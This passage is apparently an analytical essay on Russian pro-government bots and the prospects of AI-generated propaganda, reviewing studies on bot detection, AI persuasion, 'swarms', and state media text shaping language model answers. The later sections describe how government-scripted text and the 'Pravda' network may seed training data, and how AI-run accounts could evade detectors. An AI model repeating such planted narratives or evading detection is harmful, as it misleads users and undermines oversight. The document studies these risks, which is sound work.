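They call one of them "manipulability", meaning that someone must be able to change what the bots do, for example by turning up their activity on a particular day. The changes in volume rule out bots with a fixed schedule, which would post the same amount every day. They also consider bots programmed in advance to react to activists' tweets. They argue that the activity of such bots would closely follow the activists', but a fivefold rise in activists' tweets came with only one extra tweet per bot.

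That comparison is weaker than it seems because one figure is a ratio and the other is an absolute number. For a bot that averages half a tweet a day, one extra tweet triples its daily output. That is less than a fivefold increase, but close enough that at least some of the bots could still have been reacting automatically.

Holidays might offer another way to look for signs that people manage the bots. Almond, Du and Vogel (2022), in *Reduced Trolling on Russian Holidays and Daily US Presidential Election Odds*, found that Russian trolling fell by 35% on Russian holidays. Bots can run on holidays, so a similar drop in their activity would suggest that people were adjusting it by hand.

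The team's other assumption, which they call "identifiability", is harder to defend. It requires that the effect of a protest or spike can be separated from the effects of everything else that happened that day. To check this for protests, the team used a structural topic model, which finds groups of words that tend to appear together and estimates how common each group is on different days. The topics that stood out on protest days all concerned the protests or their causes, which makes it less likely that some unrelated event explains the bots' activity on those days.

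The article describes no similar check for spike days, the basis of the main result. It notes that only two spikes fell on protest days, but other news could still explain the spikes. The same event could easily have made both opposition accounts and pro-government bots more active. If Putin gives a major speech, for example, opposition accounts may comment on it line by line while pro-government bots repeat the headlines. The bots would then post more tweets, retweet more accounts and mention Putin more often, with little change in mentions of Navalny, which is the pattern the study found on spike days.

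Online agenda control can also explain the pattern, because bots that try to draw attention away from the opposition have good reason to avoid its leader's name and talk about Putin. The four counts fit both this tactic and an ordinary response to the news. The monthly adjustment doesn't separate the two, because a speech that dominates one day's news barely affects the rest of the month. The short-lived spike effect also fits both explanations.

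Some evidence suggests that the bots reacted to news. In the 2019 memo, Stukal and colleagues compared the number of tweets by neutral and pro-government bots over time and found a rank correlation of 0.60, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that the two always rise and fall in the same order. They thought both kinds of bot were most likely reacting to similar political events. Neutral bots would make a good comparison group because they had no obvious reason to fight the opposition. If they also posted about three times as much during opposition spikes, news would be the better explanation, while an increase only among pro-government bots would make the case for agenda control much stronger.

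The ten placebo days cannot replace this comparison because they were chosen at random, and most days have no exceptional news. A stricter test would have used days with major political news but no opposition spike.

Tucker and his coauthors acknowledge in a footnote to the 2022 article that cause and effect could also run the other way, with the government's own actions driving opposition activity. For example, an arrest in the morning could set off both angry tweets from activists and a planned wave of support from bots, and a daily count would not show which came first.

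### Who was reading?

The study measured what bots posted, not what people saw or came to believe. Yermolay had only six followers, so few people may have seen its 12,000 tweets, although anyone searching for a political keyword might still have found them.

Twitter's audience in Russia was also narrow, mostly activists and specialized communities. Few ordinary citizens would have seen the bots there directly. Tucker and his coauthors argue that the platform still mattered because journalists used it to find and choose stories, so a change in conversation there could reach a wider public through the news. They did not test whether this happened.

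Measuring the bots' effect on readers would be difficult. Stukal and Philippov note in *Promoting a Leader or a Cause?* that the necessary experiments may be unfeasible or unethical, so they simulated a Twitter-like platform instead. A simulation can show how bots might influence users under given assumptions, but it can't measure the effect these 1,516 bots had in Russia.

Without evidence about readers, the loyalty motive also remains possible. Stukal and colleagues note that a surge of opposition activity gives bot managers a good opportunity to prove their loyalty or ask for more money. A manager with that aim would make the bots more active on the same days as one who wanted to control the online agenda, even if hardly anyone was reading.

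## What the findings imply for AI-generated propaganda (2023 to 2026)

The bots in the NYU data mostly copied or shared other people's words. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, anyone who runs such accounts has been able to write new posts for them with generative AI (models that produce text, images, sound or video on request).

### What Tucker predicted

In July 2023 Tucker wrote an op-ed for The Hill, *AI could create a disinformation nightmare in the 2024 election*. He argued that social media had already made false stories almost free to spread, and that AI was now removing the work of writing the story or doctoring the picture. He expected pictures to be easier to deal with than text. A developer can build a watermark into an image when the AI makes it, and platforms can then label the image without having to decide what is true. Text loses any such mark as soon as someone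 copies and pastes it.

Six months later he was more doubtful. In *Misunderstood mechanics*, an article for the Brookings Institution, Sanderson, Messing and Tucker (2024) called many of the fears overblown. News made up only about 14% of what Americans watched and read, and most of it came from television. On Twitter in 2016, 1% of users had been exposed to 80% of the fake news. Most voters had also chosen a party long before election day. They still thought AI might change things. It could produce more and better fakes, and TikTok could show them to people who did not already agree, because it recommends videos from strangers. Fear of AI could also do damage if politicians used it to dismiss genuine recordings as fake. Sanderson, Messing and Tucker wanted researchers to test these ideas before anyone relied on them.

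Both articles were forecasts, and the 2024 elections fitted the doubts about AI propaganda better than the alarm. By May 2024, the Alan Turing Institute in Britain had found AI interference in 19 of more than 100 national elections since 2023, according to Government Technology. The institute saw no clear sign that results had differed from what the polls suggested. That is a crude test, since a fake that circulated early enough could have affected the polls too, and the count predates the US election. Linzer and Harper (2025), in *Countdown to the Midterms*, reviewed the whole year and also found no widespread catastrophe, but warned against mistaking this for stability. In November 2026 Tucker told the news agency AFP that deepfakes had always seemed "just around the corner and not quite here", according to CSMAP, his research centre at NYU.

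He is less relaxed about AI in general. Persily and Tucker (2026) edited *Artificial Intelligence, Politics, and Political Science*, the report of an American Political Science Association task force, with chapters by about 60 scholars. In CSMAP's *How Will AI Reshape Politics?*, which announced the volume, Tucker said that AI's impact on politics as a whole, including jobs and national security, could be "much more dramatic" than that of social media. Other scholars wrote the chapter relevant to propaganda, *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*. In it, Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026) expect the fears to exceed the actual effects, because most people will go on following little political news and lasting changes of opinion are hard to produce. They expect AI to matter most for groups that previously lacked the means to make propaganda, and in states that control how AI is developed.

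### Cheap bots learn to talk

Tucker's point about cost applies less to bots than to fake news stories. Bots were already so cheap that generative AI can hardly make them cheaper, but it can make each account write differently and let the accounts answer people. Stukal and colleagues thought human trolls might be better than bots at conversation. Their paper came out before ChatGPT, so this reading of what AI adds is an inference from it.

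Russian operators have certainly tried AI. The US Justice Department disrupted an AI-assisted Russian bot farm in July 2024, and there are signs of AI writing from a year earlier on VKontakte, Russia's most popular social network. For *Bots On Russian Social Media*, a joint study by the websites Re:Russia and Novaya Gazeta Europe, Sokolova analysed 7.3 million comments that 120,000 accounts posted on VKontakte in 2023. The monitoring project Botnadzor had identified the accounts by their similar patterns of activity and checked most of them by hand. Sokolova calls them all bots, but they include paid trolls.

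The pro-government accounts came in two kinds. "Evil" ones wrote almost three quarters of all the comments. They raged about Ukraine and the West, and over a fifth of their comments were replies that insulted or supported other users. "Good" ones posted cheerful remarks about life in Russia and its wish for peace. Sokolova thinks that people wrote the angry comments and a neural network wrote most of the cheerful ones. The cheerful accounts were the only kind that did not post more on weekdays than at weekends.

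If Sokolova is right, operators in 2023 used software for cheerleading and people for arguments, much as Stukal and colleagues would have expected. But a weekday pattern is weak proof of who wrote a comment, because operators can also schedule a program to post during office hours. The cheerleading also differed from what the NYU team had measured on Twitter. Pro-government bots there mentioned Putin more often during spikes in opposition activity, whereas for most of the year only 1–3% of the angry VKontakte comments mentioned him.

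People may since have lost their advantage in conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI changed people's views more than expert human persuaders did. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect was much smaller but still detectable, while the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The AI seems to have been more persuasive because of how much information it gave in each conversation. A bot that replies under a news post would struggle to get the same result, because it has room for only a few sentences and the other person can scroll past.

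### More text, same number of readers

About two thirds of the pro-government bots' tweets were retweets, which suggests that writing was never their main limit. Better writing would not have found an audience for Yermolay, the bot with six followers. The NYU team did not draw this conclusion about AI, but Simon and Altay make a similar argument in *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025), a report for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that attention is the main bottleneck, because the internet already holds plenty of false stories that nobody reads, and people who read false stories mostly seek them out. More stories will therefore change little unless some demand is still unmet.

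Sanderson and colleagues had compared false stories to lottery tickets. Hardly any story reaches more than a handful of people, but someone who buys enough tickets will eventually win. If each of n stories has the same independent chance p of breaking through, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Suppose each story has a one in 10,000 chance of becoming a hit. The chance of at least one hit is then about 10% with 1,000 stories and about 63% with 10,000, assuming each story's chance stays the same however many there are. If ten times as many stories compete for the same amount of attention, each story's chance might fall to one in 100,000, and 10,000 stories would again have only about a 10% chance of producing a hit. Tucker's article and the Knight report differ mainly on what happens to each story's chance as the number of stories grows, and neither includes a measurement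 of it.

AI could still help accounts that only amplify other people's posts by filling their profiles with ordinary chat between the retweets, so that platforms take longer to notice them.

### Finding bots that do not repeat themselves

Copied text was one of the team's best early clues that an account was a bot. A language model can remove this clue by rewording a message for each account. This loss matters less for detecting political bots, which repeated texts far less than neutral bots did.

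The team's later detector also used clues that do not depend on wording, such as the timing of an account's tweets. Botnadzor's work suggests that patterns of activity can still expose accounts whose text comes from a neural network, though nobody knows how many such accounts it missed.

These clues may disappear too. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) explain in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* that detectors usually look for accounts whose activity is too similar to be a coincidence. AI agents can vary their slang, their profile pictures and the times at which they post, though a few lines of code can vary the times without AI. A common purpose is harder to hide, because accounts promoting the same story all have to mention it, link to it or share it. But real activists do the same thing during a protest, so a detector that looks for joint action may flag the people whom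 pro-government bots are meant to drown out.

The training labels could be a bigger problem, because they came from students' judgements. In research that Schroeder and colleagues cite, people rated AI-written falsehoods as more human-like than those written by humans. If students mistake more AI-run accounts for people, a classifier trained on their labels will miss more of them. Tucker anticipated part of this problem in 2023, when he wrote that finding AI-written text would require other AI systems, whose results would invite accusations of bias.

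Researchers also have less data because Twitter, now called X, ended cheap access in 2023. The NYU team had already collected its tens of millions of tweets. CSMAP described the barriers to getting social media data in comments to the British regulator Ofcom in July 2025, and OSoMe's *Annual Report* (2026), from Indiana University's social media observatory, describes them as increasing. Joint action is visible only to those who can see many accounts at once, which now mostly means the platforms themselves.

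### Writing for chatbots

The NYU team had suspected that headline bots were aimed at search engines. Tucker's later research tests a related idea on large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which learn from enormous amounts of web text. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which Tucker wrote with six co-authors, investigates whether governments that control their media also influence chatbots. Tucker and his co-authors drew this implication for AI themselves.

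The researchers started with China, where they could trace some of the government's own wording. They searched CulturaX, a public collection of training text, for long passages that overlapped with about 531,000 newspaper articles based on government scripts and 199,000 articles from an app that carries approved news. About 3.1 million of the Chinese documents in CulturaX matched. That was only 1.64% of them, but 41 times the number from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so the wording had spread widely across the web.

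Companies keep the training data of commercial models secret, so the team gave these models the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of state media and checked whether they could supply the rest. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the Chinese web.

The next experiment tested whether such text changes a model's answers. The team further trained Llama 2, a model that anyone can download and modify, on scripted news, other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates, or general Chinese web text. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. The other texts had a weaker effect in the same direction. When the team asked in Chinese whether China was an autocracy, the original model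 answered yes, but the model trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China was a democracy.

To look for the same influence in commercial models, the team asked them the same questions in Chinese and English. Nine research assistants compared pairs of answers from OpenAI's GPT-3.5, shown in a single language and without labels. On questions about China, they judged the answer to the Chinese-language question more favourable to the government 75.3% of the time. On other questions, they did so about half the time, as expected by chance. The pattern was similar when an AI model judged answers to real users' questions about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party.

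Finally, the team compared 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their language. Russia was not among them. The less press freedom a country had, the more the models' answers in its language tended to favour its government, compared with their answers in English.

The Llama experiment is the strongest part of this evidence, because the researchers changed the training text and saw the answers change. But the original model had been trained on little Chinese text, so a few thousand articles may have influenced it more than they would a commercial model. The comparisons between languages show only correlations, and Chinese writing might favour Beijing even without government scripts. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that each study has other possible explanations and base their conclusion on all six together. They also repeated three of the studies on newer models,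 with the same results.

The researchers believe that the influence so far has been unintentional, but worry that governments will now seek it deliberately. They think an institution is most likely to influence a model if it publishes a great deal, repeats its key phrases, and writes in a language that is scarce in the training data and spoken mainly in one country. Russia's headline bots met the first two conditions. Their identical headlines made them easy to detect, but repetition also helps a model learn a phrase, unless the developer removes duplicates before training.

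Some pro-Kremlin sites may already be trying this. Schroeder and colleagues describe the "Pravda" network, which copies articles across hundreds of web addresses and has poor interfaces and few human visitors. They conclude that it is aimed mainly at the software that gathers text for language models. Like the explanation of the headline bots, this is a guess about purpose based on behaviour.

Chatbots can also start repeating false stories within days. On October 20, 2026, a day after early voting began in Texas, a video appeared that falsely accused the Democratic Senate candidate James Talarico of misconduct. It had links to Russia and was probably AI-generated. Jessica Brandt wrote in *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, for the Council on Foreign Relations, that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated the video's claims. Her article came out 13 days after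 the video, so the tools had probably found the claims through live web searches rather than in their training data. People who would ignore an unknown account may well believe an answer from Google.

### Who saw it, and did it work?

The best-known evidence on reach and effect concerns Russian trolls in the 2016 US election. A 2023 study in *Nature Communications*, which Tucker co-wrote, found that 1% of Twitter users received 70% of the exposure to the trolls' posts, and found no link between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarization or voting. Sanderson and colleagues add that users saw 25 times as many posts from national news media as from the trolls, and that most of the people the trolls reached were already strongly partisan Republicans.

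A result like this cannot rule out small effects, and a small effect can decide a close election. In addition, the study measured opinions and votes, but the pro-government bots in Russia may have been meant to change the subject. Researchers at Clemson University have tried to measure that kind of success by following invented stories about Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, through social media and into Google searches. The stories came from a Russian campaign known as Storm-1516. *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026) describes the goal of such campaigns as changing what people talk about, which is close to online agenda control. Searches are better evidence of attention than retweets, which bots can supply, but some people search for a story because they doubt it.

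The VKontakte figures mostly measure potential reach. By the end of 2023, the groups where bots wrote more than 100 comments a week had 62 million subscribers in total, up from 33 million in January. The true audience was smaller, because many people belong to several groups and not everyone reads the comments. In 45 news groups, the bots' share of comments rose over the year from a fifth to a quarter, but only because real users commented less. Sokolova argues that hostile replies put people off joining in. Users may also have been afraid, since Russia prosecuted 779 people for social media posts in 2022.

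### AI swarms and the sceptics

In a 2026 *Science* article, Schroeder and colleagues say they believe AI can remove the limits that held back the trolls of 2016. They warn of "swarms", groups of AI-controlled accounts that keep their own identities and memories, pursue a common goal in different voices, and adapt to people's reactions with little human supervision. A swarm could test huge numbers of messages, keep the ones that work and make a fringe view look widely shared. The best evidence for the warning is that language models have shifted deep-seated beliefs in laboratory studies and that AI-made fakes have already turned up in several countries' elections, which shows that some parts of the threat exist. Schroeder and colleagues say that whether swarms harm democracy depends partly on what platforms choose to reward.

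Simon and Altay's best evidence is that ordinary persuasion works poorly. They cite an analysis of 40 field experiments, which found that campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on which candidate Americans chose in general elections. In another experiment, 1.7 million persuadable voters saw an average of 754 political ads each over eight months, and the ads had minimal impact. If well-funded campaigns achieve so little, an anonymous account probably won't do much better with the same kind of message.

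Ads, however, are a poor guide to the effects of conversation. Simon and Altay accept that talking to an AI can change people's opinions, but they point out that participants in the experiments that showed this were paid. It is unclear whether anyone would talk to a political bot for that long without being paid, and this is probably the most important thing to find out about swarms.

Their argument also covers only broadly democratic countries, where people can fall back on news sources they trust. The Russian state blocks many such sources. A bot there may help the government by making its critics think they are alone, even if it changes no one's political opinions.
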